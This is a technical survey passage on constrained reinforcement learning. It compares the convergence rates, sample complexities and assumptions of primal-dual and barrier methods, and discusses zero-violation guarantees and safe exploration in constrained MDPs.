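The Mars rover always starts in the same corner, so its task violates the assumption that ρ is positive in every state. In an unconstrained problem, a designer with a simulator can train from random cells instead, because some policy is optimal from every starting state. This is harder in a constrained problem because the optimal policy depends on ρ, and a policy that meets the limit on average over random starting cells may violate it when the rover starts in the corner.

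Many proofs rely on coverage to turn a statement about average values into one about the policy in each state, since the error could be large in a state that has no weight in the average. Lu and colleagues avoid this step. The best response gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), and changing λ changes every Q value by at most the change in λ times 1/(1−γ). A small change in λ therefore changes the action probabilities only slightly in every state, however rarely a policy visits it. The NPG steps also converge in all states at once, given exact values everywhere.

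Lu and colleagues list coverage as a requirement for RPG-PD, but Ding and colleagues say their method does not need it, and their theorem does not include it. The structure of the proof supports Ding and colleagues. Φ_t weights states by how often the regularised optimal policy visits them. The performance difference lemma uses the same weights when it compares that policy with π_t, so any state that contributes to the error in value also contributes to Φ_t.

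The table lists the rates from the papers' theorems for tabular policies, without logarithmic factors except for OPG-PD. Every theorem except the augmented Lagrangian one explicitly assumes a positive Slater margin.

| Method | Work for errors of ε | Coverage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ updates | Not assumed | Floor on action probabilities |
| OPG-PD | log²(1/ε) updates | Required | Unique optimal state visits, problem-dependent constants |
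| Augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations | Required, according to its authors' later paper | Inner loop |
| Regularised dual descent | 1/ε² gradient evaluations | Not assumed | Inner loop |
| The same with one policy step per round | 1/ε⁵ gradient evaluations | Not assumed | Extra policy steps at the end |
| The same with a warm start | 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations | Not assumed | Accurate first policy, extra policy steps at the end |
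| Tran and colleagues' online method | 1/ε⁶ episodes | Not assumed | Finite number of steps per episode, reuse of old data |

For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, NPG-PD's guarantee for the average requires 10,000 updates. For a single final policy, the best single-loop guarantee without a coverage assumption requires 10 million, and RPG-PD's requires 1 trillion. Dual descent with an inner loop requires only 10,000, up to logarithmic factors, so guaranteeing a single policy does not in itself require a slower rate.

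## Sampling error and restricted policy classes

The count of 10,000 for dual descent assumes exact gradients and a separate set of parameters for every state. A program that trains a robot instead estimates values from a limited number of runs, and its neural network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of angles and velocities. Theorems that cover this case require more data and further assumptions, and most of them contain an error term that more training doesn't remove.

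### Updates, trajectories and environment steps

The T in a 1/√T bound may count policy updates, trajectories or environment steps, and these numbers can differ by a factor of millions. In the sample-based version of NPG-PD, Ding and colleagues estimate a policy's utility by running the policy and stopping with probability 1−γ after each step. The run reaches step t with probability γ^t, so the expected undiscounted sum of its utilities equals the discounted value.

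The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, a policy that picks each action half the time has a utility of 5, and the estimate from one run has a standard deviation of 5. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 requires averaging 2,500 runs.

An advantage estimate takes three runs. The program starts from a state and action drawn from a chosen distribution ν₀, follows the policy until the run stops, and keeps the state-action pair it reaches. It then continues from that pair to estimate Q, and runs once more from the same state with a fresh action to estimate V. At γ = 0.99 each run lasts about 100 steps, so one estimate takes about 300 steps. Ignoring constants, NPG-PD needs a hundred million trajectories for errors of 0.01, which take about 30 billion environment steps.

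Published comparisons do not always distinguish exact updates from trajectories. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, by Mondal and Aggarwal, lists a sample complexity of 1/ε² for tabular NPG-PD. Ding and colleagues' own table gives 1/ε² as the number of exact updates and 1/ε⁴ as the number of trajectories.

### The natural gradient as a regression

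The natural policy gradient is the product of an inverse Fisher matrix and a gradient, and a learner knows neither. Compatible function approximation, an idea that Ding and colleagues take from Kakade, avoids computing them separately. The vector ∇ log π(a | s), called the score, measures how the log-probability of an action responds to each parameter. The natural gradient direction is the vector w that best predicts the advantages from the scores, so it minimises

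E_ν(w) = E_{(s,a)∼ν} [ ( Adv(s, a) − w · ∇ log π(a | s) )² ]

where ν weights state-action pairs by how often the current policy visits them. In the one-state example, let the only parameter be the log-odds of A. The scores are 1 − p for A and −p for B, which are also the reward advantages, so w = 1 predicts them perfectly. For the utility, w = −1 does.

NPG-PD fits w by stochastic gradient descent, using one advantage estimate for each of K small steps. The resulting error adds a term of order 1/√K to the bounds on the average gap and on the constraint error. T and K must each be of order 1/ε² to bring both 1/√T and 1/√K down to ε, so the total number of trajectories is of order 1/ε⁴.

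The 1/√K term depends on an assumption about the policy class called Fisher non-degeneracy. Ding and colleagues note that the term becomes K^(−1/4) under weaker assumptions. K must then be of order 1/ε⁴, and the total number of trajectories rises to order 1/ε⁶. For ε = 0.01, that is a trillion trajectories instead of a hundred million. The 2020 version of NPG-PD also had a sample bound of order 1/ε⁶, which held only if the value estimates were bounded.

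### Letting the noise average out

NPG-PD uses K samples to make each policy step accurate, but only one run for each multiplier step. One run is enough because the multiplier's step size β is small, and random errors that average to zero largely cancel over thousands of small steps.

PD-ANPG, Mondal and Aggarwal's algorithm, uses the same effect for the policy. Let w_t be the estimated direction at update t and w_t^⋆ the exact one. The average gap in the Lagrangian is at most

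√ε_bias + G₁ · (average bias) + (G₂α/2) · (average of ‖w_t‖²) + KL₀/(αT)

Here G₁ bounds the length of the score, G₂ bounds how quickly the score changes with the parameters, and KL₀ is the initial divergence from the optimal policy. The term with ε_bias is zero if the policy class can represent every policy. The bias is the distance between w_t^⋆ and the expected value of w_t. Earlier proofs used the whole error of w_t there, including noise. In PD-ANPG's bound, the noise appears only in the third term, where it is multiplied by the small step size α, so it doesn't have to shrink when α is of order 1/√T.

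The gradient of E_ν is linear in w and its sample estimates are unbiased, so the expected value of w follows the same path as a run with exact gradients. That run converges geometrically if E_ν is strongly convex, so the bias shrinks very quickly. About log(1/ε) samples per update are therefore enough, which reduces the total to order 1/ε² environment steps, up to logarithmic factors.

PD-ANPG adds momentum to the regression steps, so each step also uses earlier gradient estimates. The saving may not come from momentum. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) bounds the bias of the same regression by a constant times exp(−μ_F K/(40G₁²)), where μ_F is the smallest eigenvalue that the Fisher matrix can have. Plain gradient descent with a fixed step of 1/G₁² multiplies the expected error by 1 − μ_F/G₁² at each step, which is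 a faster decrease than that bound gives.

PD-ANPG's sample bound grows as (1−γ)^(−7), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten million. Mondal and Aggarwal compare it with a lower bound of order 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²) from Vaswani and colleagues. The fifth power of 1−γ applies when no constraint violation is allowed, whereas PD-ANPG's theorem allows a violation of ε. The bound is therefore optimal in ε but further from optimal in γ than the comparison suggests.

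### What Fisher non-degeneracy excludes

A policy class is Fisher non-degenerate if the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix stay above a fixed number μ_F > 0 for every setting of the parameters. Moving the parameters in any direction then noticeably changes the policy's behaviour. Without this property, the regression loss is nearly flat in some directions, and geometric convergence is lost.

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues pointed to a result by Ni and Kamgarpour that log-linear policies fail this condition. A log-linear policy is a softmax policy whose parameters multiply given features of the state and action. The one-parameter policy in the one-state example is log-linear. Its Fisher information, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at even odds but less than 0.001 when the policy picks A once in a thousand steps, and it has no positive lower bound. Tabular softmax policies also fail, because adding the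 same number to all the parameters of one state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Fisher information matrix always has a zero eigenvalue.

Mondal and Aggarwal note that softmax policies can satisfy the condition if their parameters stay within a finite interval. This rules out policies that are close to deterministic, and a wider interval requires more samples per update. By their formula, shrinking the bias by a factor of 1,000 takes about 3,100 samples per update if p stays between 0.1 and 0.9, and about 277,000 if p may fall to 0.001.

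The theorems assume that the condition holds for all real parameter values and that the score is bounded, but no policy class for the one-state example satisfies both assumptions. With two or more parameters, the scores of A and B lie along a single line, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue. With one parameter θ, the Fisher information is p′(θ)²/(p(1 − p)). If this stays above μ_F while the score stays bounded, p must stay bounded away from 0 and 1, and p′ must stay bounded away from 0. But p would then rise or fall at some minimum rate along the whole real line, which is impossible because p lies between 0 and 1. A suitable class can exist when there are more actions, but the example shows that the two assumptions are restrictive in combination.

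For log-linear policies, Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the Q values directly to the features instead of fitting the advantages to the scores. The relevant matrix is then the average of φφᵀ, where φ is the feature vector of a state-action pair, and it doesn't vanish as the policy becomes deterministic. Runs start from ν₀, so at least a share 1−γ of the weight in this average always lies on ν₀. In the one-state example with one feature per action, a uniform ν₀ and γ = 0.9, the eigenvalues never fall below 0.05. The method requires a simulator that can start a run from any chosen state and action.

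### Three sources of error

When the policy class is restricted, no w may predict all the advantages. By the performance difference lemma, the gap of the current policy is 1/(1−γ) times its average advantage under ν^⋆, the distribution of state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits. Ding and colleagues' proof in effect splits this advantage into three parts:

Adv = w_t · score + (w_t^⋆ − w_t) · score + (Adv − w_t^⋆ · score)

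The update uses the part that w_t predicts to reduce the divergence from the optimal policy, and summing over all updates leaves an optimisation error of order 1/√T. The middle part is the estimation error, which comes from fitting w with finitely many samples. The last part is the transfer error, which arises because w_t^⋆ is the best fit for the pairs that the current policy visits, while the proof requires a fit for those that the optimal policy visits. The number ε_bias is an upper bound on the mean square of the transfer error under ν^⋆, for both the reward and the utility.

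For smooth policy classes, the theorem reads

average gap ≤ C₃/((1−γ)⁵√T) + ((1 + 2/ξ)/(1−γ)²) ( √ε_bias + √(R ε_est/(1−γ)) )

constraint error of the average ≤ C₄/((1−γ)⁴√T) + ((2 + ξ)/(1−γ)) ( √ε_bias + √(R ε_est/(1−γ)) )

where the left sides are expectations over the sampling. The number ε_est bounds the squared estimation error, and R measures how well ν₀ covers the directions in parameter space that matter to the optimal policy. R replaces the coverage assumption of the tabular theorems. For log-linear policies it can be finite even if ν₀ misses many states, as long as combinations of the covered features produce the features of the missing ones.

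A small problem shows that the error floor can be an actual loss in return. At each step the agent sees "left" or "right" with equal probability, regardless of its past actions. Action A earns 1 on "left" and 0 on "right", action B earns the reverse, and γ is 0.9. The best policy earns 10. A one-parameter class that picks A with the same probability on both signals earns 5 at every setting. When that probability is 1/2, A's advantage is 1/2 on "left" and −1/2 on "right", so the best fit is w = 0 and training leaves the policy unchanged. The optimal policy always picks the action with advantage 1/2, so ε_bias is at least 1/4. Without a constraint, the proof bounds the remaining gap by √ε_bias/(1−γ). With ε_bias = 1/4 this bound is 5, which equals the gap between this class and the best policy.

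The bound can have a large floor even when the fit is good. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 5, the bound on the gap includes the term 140√ε_bias. Keeping this term below 0.1 requires a root-mean-square error below about 0.0007 in advantages that can be as large as 10.

A designer cannot measure ε_bias during training, because it depends on which state-action pairs the unknown optimal policy visits. Ding and colleagues bound it by taking the fit's error on the pairs the current policy visits, which is measurable, and multiplying that error by the largest ratio of ν^⋆ to ν₀, divided by 1−γ. If the optimal policy spends 20% of its time on a pair that receives 1% of the starts, and γ is 0.9, this factor is at least 200.

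ε_bias also differs from the parametrisation gap in the duality argument, which measures how closely the class can imitate any given policy. Strong duality can fail within a restricted class, so the proof compares every update with the best policy of any kind, for which duality holds, and lets the error terms absorb the difference.

The published constant for the optimisation error is much larger than the proof requires. In the one-state example, the one-parameter class fits the advantages exactly, so the other two errors are zero when the values are exact. The printed bound guarantees an average gap of 0.1 only after about 3.8 trillion updates. One line of the proof omits a factor 1/(1−γ), and restoring it lowers the number of updates to about 23 million, close to the 17 million of the tabular proof. C₃ also contains 1/ξ where the proof gives 1/ξ², so the printed constant can be too small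 when the margin ξ is below 1.

### The constraint bound for neural networks

The T^(−1/4) constraint bound for NPG-PD that Xu and colleagues cited in CRPO's favour is out of date. The extended NPG-PD paper improves the bound to 1/√T, the same rate as CRPO, with the same kind of update. Ding and colleagues explain that their earlier proof used a standard argument from online optimisation, which gave a slower rate than in the tabular case, whereas the newer proof uses the duality lemma. The gap between the two methods therefore came from the proof rather than from the use of a multiplier.

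CRPO's theorem for neural networks has a floor of its own. The network has one hidden layer of m units, and training changes only the weights that lead into them. With high probability, both errors are at most of order

1/((1−γ)√T) + m^(−1/8)/(1−γ)^2.5

up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent comes from evaluating the policy. After about √m steps of temporal-difference learning, the squared error of the value estimates is of order m^(−1/4), and its square root is m^(−1/8).

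The width term falls so slowly that halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. It is about 0.55 for 128 units, the size of each of the two hidden layers in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and 0.1 for a hundred million units. These values leave out all constants and the factor 1/(1−γ)^2.5, which is about 316 at γ = 0.9. With that factor included, reducing the term to 0.1 takes 10^28 units.

The printed tolerance η also contains a term of order m/√T, although the bounds contain only 1/√T. A policy that CRPO returns may exceed the constraint limit by up to η, so if the extra factor m is intended, it should also appear in the constraint bound. Wide networks would then need far more updates.

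#### The kernel regime

The theorem keeps the network's weights within a fixed distance of their random starting values. This limit applies to all the weights together, so in a network with m units, a typical unit's weights move by at most about that distance divided by √m. If the distance is 10 and m is a hundred million, that is 0.001. Changes this small switch hardly any units on or off for a given input, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of features fixed at random before training. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. Convergence proofs for linear functions then apply to the network, with an error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

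The regime excludes much of what people use neural networks for, because a network that learns a new representation of its inputs, such as a detector for obstacles, moves far from its starting weights. Xu and colleagues must also assume that the Q values of every policy in the class belong to a family of infinitely wide networks of this kind. Otherwise, widening the network doesn't by itself remove the error.

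Another assumption limits the probability that a feature vector lies near any given plane through the origin. Xu and colleagues expect most ergodic problems to satisfy it, but no problem with finitely many states and actions does. Each state-action pair's feature vector lies on some plane through the origin, so the pair's whole probability lies on that plane. The assumption therefore rules out the one-state example and the rover's grid, and the theorem is about continuous states.

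Satheesh and colleagues (2026) also rely on the neural tangent kernel, in a method with neural network critics. Their rate is T^(−1/4), so reducing the error tenfold requires a T ten thousand times as large.

### A single final policy from a general class

These bounds for restricted policy classes apply to an average over the iterates or to a randomly drawn iterate. In their last-iterate paper, Mondal and Aggarwal prove a guarantee for the final policy of PDR-ANPG, an algorithm that combines the regression of PD-ANPG with the regularised Lagrangian of RPG-PD.

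The entropy bonus makes sampling harder because it contains −log π(a | s), which grows without limit as an action becomes rare, so a single sample can be very large. RPG-PD keeps the action probabilities above a minimum, which is easy with a table but not with a network. Mondal and Aggarwal instead estimate the advantage of every action in the sampled state and average these estimates with weights π(a | s). The average stays bounded because p(log p)² never exceeds about 0.54. With |A| actions, each gradient estimate takes |A| + 2 runs, so the method needs a finite and fairly small set of actions.

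Let Φ_t be the same distance to the regularised saddle point as in the proof for RPG-PD, now averaged over the sampling. Apart from the small regression bias, it satisfies

Φ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ατ)Φ_t + α√ε_bias + Cα²

so it settles at about √ε_bias/τ + Cα/τ. As with RPG-PD, the errors in reward and utility are proportional to √Φ, plus a bias of order τ. The policy class therefore contributes ε_bias^(1/4)/√τ + τ. This sum is smallest when τ is of order ε_bias^(1/6), and both terms then have that size. If ε_bias is a millionth, the floor for the final policy is 0.1, compared with 0.001 for the average policy of NPG-PD, ignoring constants in both cases.

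If ε_bias is zero, PDR-ANPG reaches errors of ε with about 1/ε⁴ samples. This matches the number of updates in Tran and colleagues' recursion with exact values, so sampling adds only logarithmic factors in ε. (The printed number of updates omits a factor of log(1/ε), without which the influence of the starting point would shrink only by a factor of e².) In the paper's comparison, the best earlier last-iterate result for general policy classes is that of C-PG, which uses 1/ε⁷ samples.

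For positive ε_bias, Mondal and Aggarwal state an optimal 1/ε² rate once ε is smaller than ε_bias^(1/6). In that range, the floor accounts for most of the error. If ε_bias is 10⁻⁶, the floor is 0.1, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many samples but lowers the sum of ε and the floor only from 0.2 to 0.11.

The constraint bound applies to the average over training runs, so a violation in one run could be offset by a surplus in another. The proof limits this cancellation because Φ also bounds the average absolute difference between the final utility and the regularised optimum's. If this average is at most 0.1, the two utilities can differ by 1 or more in at most one run in ten.

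The table lists what each theorem needs for errors of order ε, without constants, logarithms or powers of 1−γ.

| Method | Policy covered | Samples | Required fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD, extended | Average of all policies | 1/ε⁴ trajectories | ε_bias of order ε² |
| PD-ANPG | Average of all policies | 1/ε² environment steps | ε_bias of order ε² |
| CRPO with neural networks | Average over N₀ for the reward, each policy in N₀ for the constraint | 1/ε⁶ learning steps | Width of order 1/ε⁸ |
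| RPG-PD, log-linear | Final policy | 1/ε⁶ | ε_bias of order ε⁸ |
| PDR-ANPG | Final policy | 1/ε⁴ | ε_bias of order ε⁶ |

For ε = 0.01, the guarantees for averages allow a root-mean-square fitting error of about 0.01, while PDR-ANPG's allows about 10⁻⁶ and RPG-PD's about 10⁻⁸. In the exact tabular setting, dual descent could guarantee a single policy at a rate no worse than that for an average, but the methods in this table need a much more accurate policy class to guarantee a single policy.

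### Long-run averages and mixing times

Many control tasks, including the robots with a torque limit, have no natural discount factor, and the designer cares about the average reward per step over a long time. At NeurIPS 2025, Xu and colleagues (a different Xu from the one behind CRPO) presented a convergence rate of 1/√T for such average-reward problems, provided the algorithm knows the mixing time. T counts environment steps, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² steps.

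The mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting state has little influence on where the agent is. Because the learner gathers its data from one long run without resets, successive states are correlated, and only samples about a mixing time apart are close to independent. If the mixing time is known, the algorithm can use it to set how long to collect data before each update.

Requiring every policy to have a finite mixing time excludes several kinds of problem. It excludes the rover's task with separate final states, for the same reason that the task fails AR-CPO's ergodicity assumption. It also excludes problems where some policy makes the agent alternate between two places on a fixed schedule. Such an agent never mixes, because its starting place determines where it is at every later step.

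Other problems mix, but slowly. Suppose a dangerous corridor joins two rooms and the agent changes rooms with probability 0.001 per step. After about 350 steps, the probability of being in each room is between 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent learns to avoid the corridor and crosses it only once in a million steps, reaching that range takes about 350,000 steps. The constraint can therefore lengthen the mixing time during training, and an estimate of the mixing time that was correct for the first policy may be far too small by the end of training.

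## Zero violation and safety during training

The guarantees for a final policy still allow it to violate the constraint by up to ε. Several papers claim zero violation instead, but they use the phrase for three different properties. Let π₀, …, π_{T−1} be the policies an algorithm tries during training and π_out the policy it returns.

- Average feasibility: (1/T) Σ_t V_g(π_t) ≥ b
- Output feasibility: V_g(π_out) ≥ b
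- Feasibility throughout training: V_g(π_t) ≥ b for every t

Average feasibility allows slack in some iterations to cancel violations in others, so a run that alternates between "always A" and "always B" satisfies it. Output feasibility doesn't restrict the policies tried before training ends. That may not matter in a simulator, but a robot that learns on real hardware has to execute every policy it tries. Feasibility throughout training is the strongest of the three properties and implies average feasibility. All three concern expected utility, so a single episode can still fall below the required level.

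Published comparisons do not always distinguish these properties. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list zero constraint violation for PD-NAC, a primal-dual actor-critic method developed by Zeng, Doan and Romberg. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, list an average violation of order ε for the same method.

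### Training for a stricter limit

If an algorithm can miss its limit by at most δ, training it with the stricter limit b + δ ensures that the result meets the original limit b. Ding and colleagues apply this idea to NPG-PD. For any ε below ξ/2, they set δ = ε and run on the order of 1/ε² updates. The average utility then reaches b, and the average optimality gap is still of order ε. Because the stricter limit reduces the Slater margin to ξ − δ, they also double the cap on the multiplier.

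The price is some reward. To bound it, take the occupancy measures of the optimal policy and the Slater policy π̄ and mix them, with weight δ/ξ on π̄. The mixture is the occupancy measure of some policy, and that policy has a utility of at least b + δ. Compared with the optimal policy, it loses

(δ/ξ) ( V_r^⋆ − V_r(π̄) ) ≤ δ / ((1−γ)ξ)

This is half the bound that Ding and colleagues use.

In the one-state example, each extra unit of utility lowers the achievable reward by exactly one unit. With the constants from the proof, the constraint error of NPG-PD is at most 0.1 after 5.1 million updates. Training with a limit of 5.1 therefore brings the average utility to at least 5 in the same number of updates, but lowers the best achievable reward from 5 to 4.9.

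The individual policies hardly change. The run still swings between "always A" and "always B", but spends slightly more time on B, and about 49% of its policies violate the original limit by nearly 5.

Raising the limit on utility reduces reward at a rate of λ^⋆, which can be much greater than one. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.05, λ^⋆ is 100. Raising the limit by 0.01 reduces the reward from five to four, and raising it by 0.05 leaves only "always B", which earns nothing. To lose at most 0.1, the designer can raise the limit by no more than 0.001, so the algorithm's constraint error must also be no more than 0.001.

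A stricter limit gives output feasibility when the algorithm already has a guarantee for its final policy. In the one-state example, RPG-PD with τ = 0.1 settles on a policy that misses the limit by 0.1. If the designer raises the limit to 5.1, the algorithm settles at p = 1/2, the optimal policy of the original problem. The correction is exact here because the shortfall is τλ_τ^⋆ and λ_τ^⋆ happens to be 1. In other problems the designer would need a bound on λ_τ^⋆. Raising the limit also works for CRPO, where an increase equal to the tolerance η makes every policy in N₀ feasible if the value estimates are exact.

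### A conservative method for restricted policy classes

Bai and colleagues use a stricter limit when the policy class cannot represent every policy. Their algorithm, C-NPG-PDA, fits the natural gradient by regression on sampled runs, as the sample-based NPG-PD does, and updates the multiplier with the limit b + δ. They prove average feasibility using on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories, from 1/ε² updates with 1/ε² samples each. The average gap is of order ε plus approximation errors.

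Strong duality can fail in a restricted policy class, so Bai and colleagues compare the original problem with the stricter one as linear programmes over occupancy measures, then add the approximation error. To do this, they assume that for every occupancy measure, the class contains a policy whose action probabilities are within a fixed distance of those of the corresponding policy. They also assume that the multipliers stay bounded and that the policy class is Fisher non-degenerate.

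Two of the paper's formulas need correction or a closer look. One gives the reward lost to the stricter limit as δ/ξ for a fully expressive policy class. In the one-state example this is δ/5, but the true loss is δ. Dividing the formula by 1−γ, as in the mixture argument, gives a valid bound, which is 2δ in this example.

The printed δ also shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of updates. After 1/ε² updates, δ is of order √ε, so the stricter limit could reduce reward by order √ε instead of ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. Keeping the reduction at order ε with this δ would take about 1/ε⁴ updates and 1/ε⁶ trajectories in total. The extended NPG-PD paper improved the same fourth-root rate to 1/√T, so a smaller δ may well be enough here too.

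Bai and colleagues tested the method on one random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.8. With δ = 0.5, the violation disappeared within 7,000 updates, whereas with δ = 0 some violation remained. The reward converged at a similar speed in both runs. A δ of 0.5 is large when utilities can range only from about −3.6 to 1.5, so this experiment does not test the small values the theory requires.

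### Why exact feasibility needs more samples

Vaswani and colleagues give sample bounds for two settings. Strict feasibility allows the returned policy no constraint violation, while relaxed feasibility allows a violation of up to ε. In both settings, the policy must earn within ε of the best feasible reward. The bounds depend on the margin only under strict feasibility.

After estimating the transition probabilities, the algorithm solves the estimated problem with the constraint limit b shifted to b′. For relaxed feasibility, b′ is b − 3ε/8. This looser limit keeps the true optimal policy feasible in the estimated problem, so the algorithm does not lose much reward. An estimation error of order ε is acceptable because relaxed feasibility allows a violation of that size.

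For strict feasibility, b′ has to lie above b by enough to cover the estimation error. But raising the limit by δ can cost as much as δ/((1−γ)ξ) in reward, where ξ is now the largest achievable margin. To keep this cost below ε, δ can be at most

ε′ = ε(1−γ)ξ

and the utility estimates must be at least this accurate. Vaswani and colleagues' theorem uses b′ = b + ε′/20. Replacing ε by ε′ in the sample bound for relaxed feasibility gives the bound for strict feasibility:

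|S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε′²) = |S||A| / ((1−γ)⁵ξ²ε²)

Strict feasibility therefore multiplies the number of samples by 1/((1−γ)ξ)², which is the square of the crude bound on λ^⋆. In the one-state example with ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, relaxed feasibility takes 200,000 samples and strict feasibility takes 800,000. If the margin is 0.05 instead of 5, relaxed feasibility still takes 200,000 samples, but strict feasibility takes 8 billion.

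To prove the matching lower bound, Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of |S||A| + 1 problems that share the same states, rewards and utilities. One is a reference, and each of the others differs from it only in the probability that one action leaves the agent where it is. This difference changes the utility by only about ε′, but it determines whether a high-reward policy is feasible. An algorithm that misses it either violates the constraint or gives up too much reward. A successful algorithm must therefore sample every state-action pair often enough to detect such a difference. The lower bound holds for γ close to 1 and small ε.

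Even strict feasibility is guaranteed only with high probability, because the samples can be unrepresentative. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the failure probability, so making that probability small takes few extra samples. A more serious limitation is that the algorithm returns a mixture policy, which meets the limit only on average over the random choice of policy.

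Recent work finds the same pattern in other settings. For long-run average rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* raises the limit by εξ/32 and needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(ε²ξ²). With several constraints, the designer has to raise every limit at once, so the relevant margin is the one that a single policy can achieve on all constraints together. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* points out that the algorithm must first compute this margin.

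A learner without a simulator must collect data by acting. For episodes of H steps, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives a sample complexity of |S||A|H³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ξ²) for strict feasibility, up to logarithmic factors. This is about as efficient as learning from a simulator. However, the strict guarantee covers only the policy returned at the end, so the learner may violate the limit during training.

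### Staying feasible with a logarithmic barrier

Ni and Kamgarpour aim for feasibility throughout training. They replace the constraint with a term that falls to minus infinity as the policy approaches the limit:

V_r(π) + σ log( V_g(π) − b )

Here σ > 0 is the weight of this barrier, and with several constraints each one has its own logarithm. The gradient is

∇V_r + ( σ / (V_g − b) ) ∇V_g

so σ/(V_g − b) acts as a multiplier that depends only on the current policy. In the one-state example with σ = 0.1, it is 0.025 when the utility is 9, rises to 1 at 5.1, and reaches 10 at 5.01. The reward and utility terms balance at 5.1, where the policy earns 4.9. The barrier therefore costs as much reward as raising the limit by 0.1. Unlike the multiplier in NPG-PD, this one responds before a violation occurs.

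A large step could still cross the barrier. To prevent this, Ni and Kamgarpour use LB-SGD, a method by Usmanova and colleagues that sets each step size from cautious estimates of the remaining margin and of how quickly the utility is changing. If these estimates hold, one update can use at most half the margin. Steps become shorter near the limit, and the number of runs needed for an accurate gradient grows as the inverse fourth power of the margin.

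#### What the designer must know

Training must start from a known policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin. When the policy nears a constraint limit, some direction in parameter space must also raise all the utilities close to their limits at some minimum rate. Without such a direction, the policy can come within about exp(−1/σ) of the limit, and the number of runs needed becomes very large.

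Convergence to a near-optimal policy requires the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix to stay above a fixed number. This relaxed version of Fisher non-degeneracy allows zero eigenvalues, so tabular softmax policies can satisfy it, but only if the designer restricts their parameters to a bounded range.

#### Probability and cost

With m constraints and T updates, all policies are feasible with probability at least 1 − mTq, where q is the failure probability allowed in each update. For one constraint and 10,000 updates, q must be one in a million to keep the total failure probability at 1%. This takes about three times as many runs per update as q = 1%, because the number of runs grows with log(1/q).

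Reaching an optimality gap of order ε takes about 1/ε² updates with 1/ε⁴ samples each, or 1/ε⁶ samples in total, up to logarithmic factors and the approximation floor. For ε = 0.01, that is a trillion samples, compared with a hundred million under the 1/ε⁴ rate that Bai and colleagues state for average feasibility. In return, the guarantee also covers the final policy, and training does not need a simulator that can start from arbitrary states.

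The dependence on the discount factor is far worse. With one constraint, the sample bound contains (1−γ)^(−22), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 10²². Each further constraint adds twelve powers of 1/(1−γ). Part of the reason is that the proof guarantees only a very small margin. In the one-state example with σ = 0.1, it guarantees that the utility stays at least about 0.00026 above the limit, although the barrier's maximum lies 0.1 above it. The theorem therefore shows that safe training is possible under these assumptions but gives no usable estimate of how long it takes.

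Ni and Kamgarpour compared LB-SGD with RPG-PD and with IPO, an earlier barrier method with a fixed step size, on a small grid task. All three stayed feasible during training, but the researchers had to tune the step sizes of RPG-PD and IPO by hand. LB-SGD found the optimal policy with fewer samples than RPG-PD. There is no matching lower bound, so it is unknown whether safe training requires 1/ε⁶ samples or whether a better method or proof could reduce this number.

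### Exploring from a known safe policy

A learner can also stay safe by accounting for uncertainty in its estimates. *DOPE* (Bura et al., 2021) develops this approach for problems with fixed-length episodes. The algorithm uses past episodes to estimate the costs and transition probabilities, with a range of plausible values for each. Before every episode, it looks for the policy with the best objective under optimistic assumptions, among those that satisfy the constraint under pessimistic ones. The optimism leads the learner to try actions it has little data on, while the pessimistic constraint limits how often it tries them.

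Early in training, the uncertainty can be so large that no policy passes the pessimistic test. The learner then runs a baseline policy that the designer already knows is safe, and switches to the optimistic-pessimistic choice once some policy passes the test. Ni and Kamgarpour describe this approach as safe with high probability, since safety depends on the true values lying within the estimated ranges.

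The one-state example shows the cost of this caution. Suppose that the learner does not know the utility of action B in advance. It observes a utility of 1 every time, but after k episodes it can be sure only that the true average is at least 1 − 1/√k. It must then choose p so that

10(1 − p)(1 − 1/√k) ≥ 5

For k below 4, even "always B" fails this test, so the learner needs its baseline. After 100 episodes, the best policy that passes earns 4.44, and after 10,000 it earns 4.95. The loss in episode k is about 5/√k, so the total over K episodes is about 10√K. The loss per episode therefore tends to zero, even though no episode uses an infeasible policy.

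The ranges must be wider to hold in all K episodes at once. With a width of √(log K / k), the learner in this example needs its baseline for about 4 log K episodes, or about 55 out of a million. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) proves a result of this kind for large problems with linear structure. Its algorithm has zero violation and runs the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times, and its total reward loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

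Both the barrier method and optimistic-pessimistic exploration need to know a safe policy at the start, and in general no algorithm can stay safe throughout training without this knowledge. Suppose the limit in the one-state example is 6 and the learner does not know which action provides the utility. A safe policy must pick that action at least 60% of the time, and no initial policy can do this for both actions.

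*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes only that a safe policy exists, not that the learner knows one, so it allows violations during exploration and seeks a bound on their total that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Its constraint is stricter in another respect, because it limits the average cost at each step, and a low cost at one step cannot make up for an excess at another.

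## What the bounds imply for a deployed system

A single final policy can cause serious harm after deployment even if its expected utility in the training environment is exactly b, which few of the theorems guarantee. Such a guarantee limits only an average over runs, steps and starting states, and it assumes that the environment and the utility function are correct.

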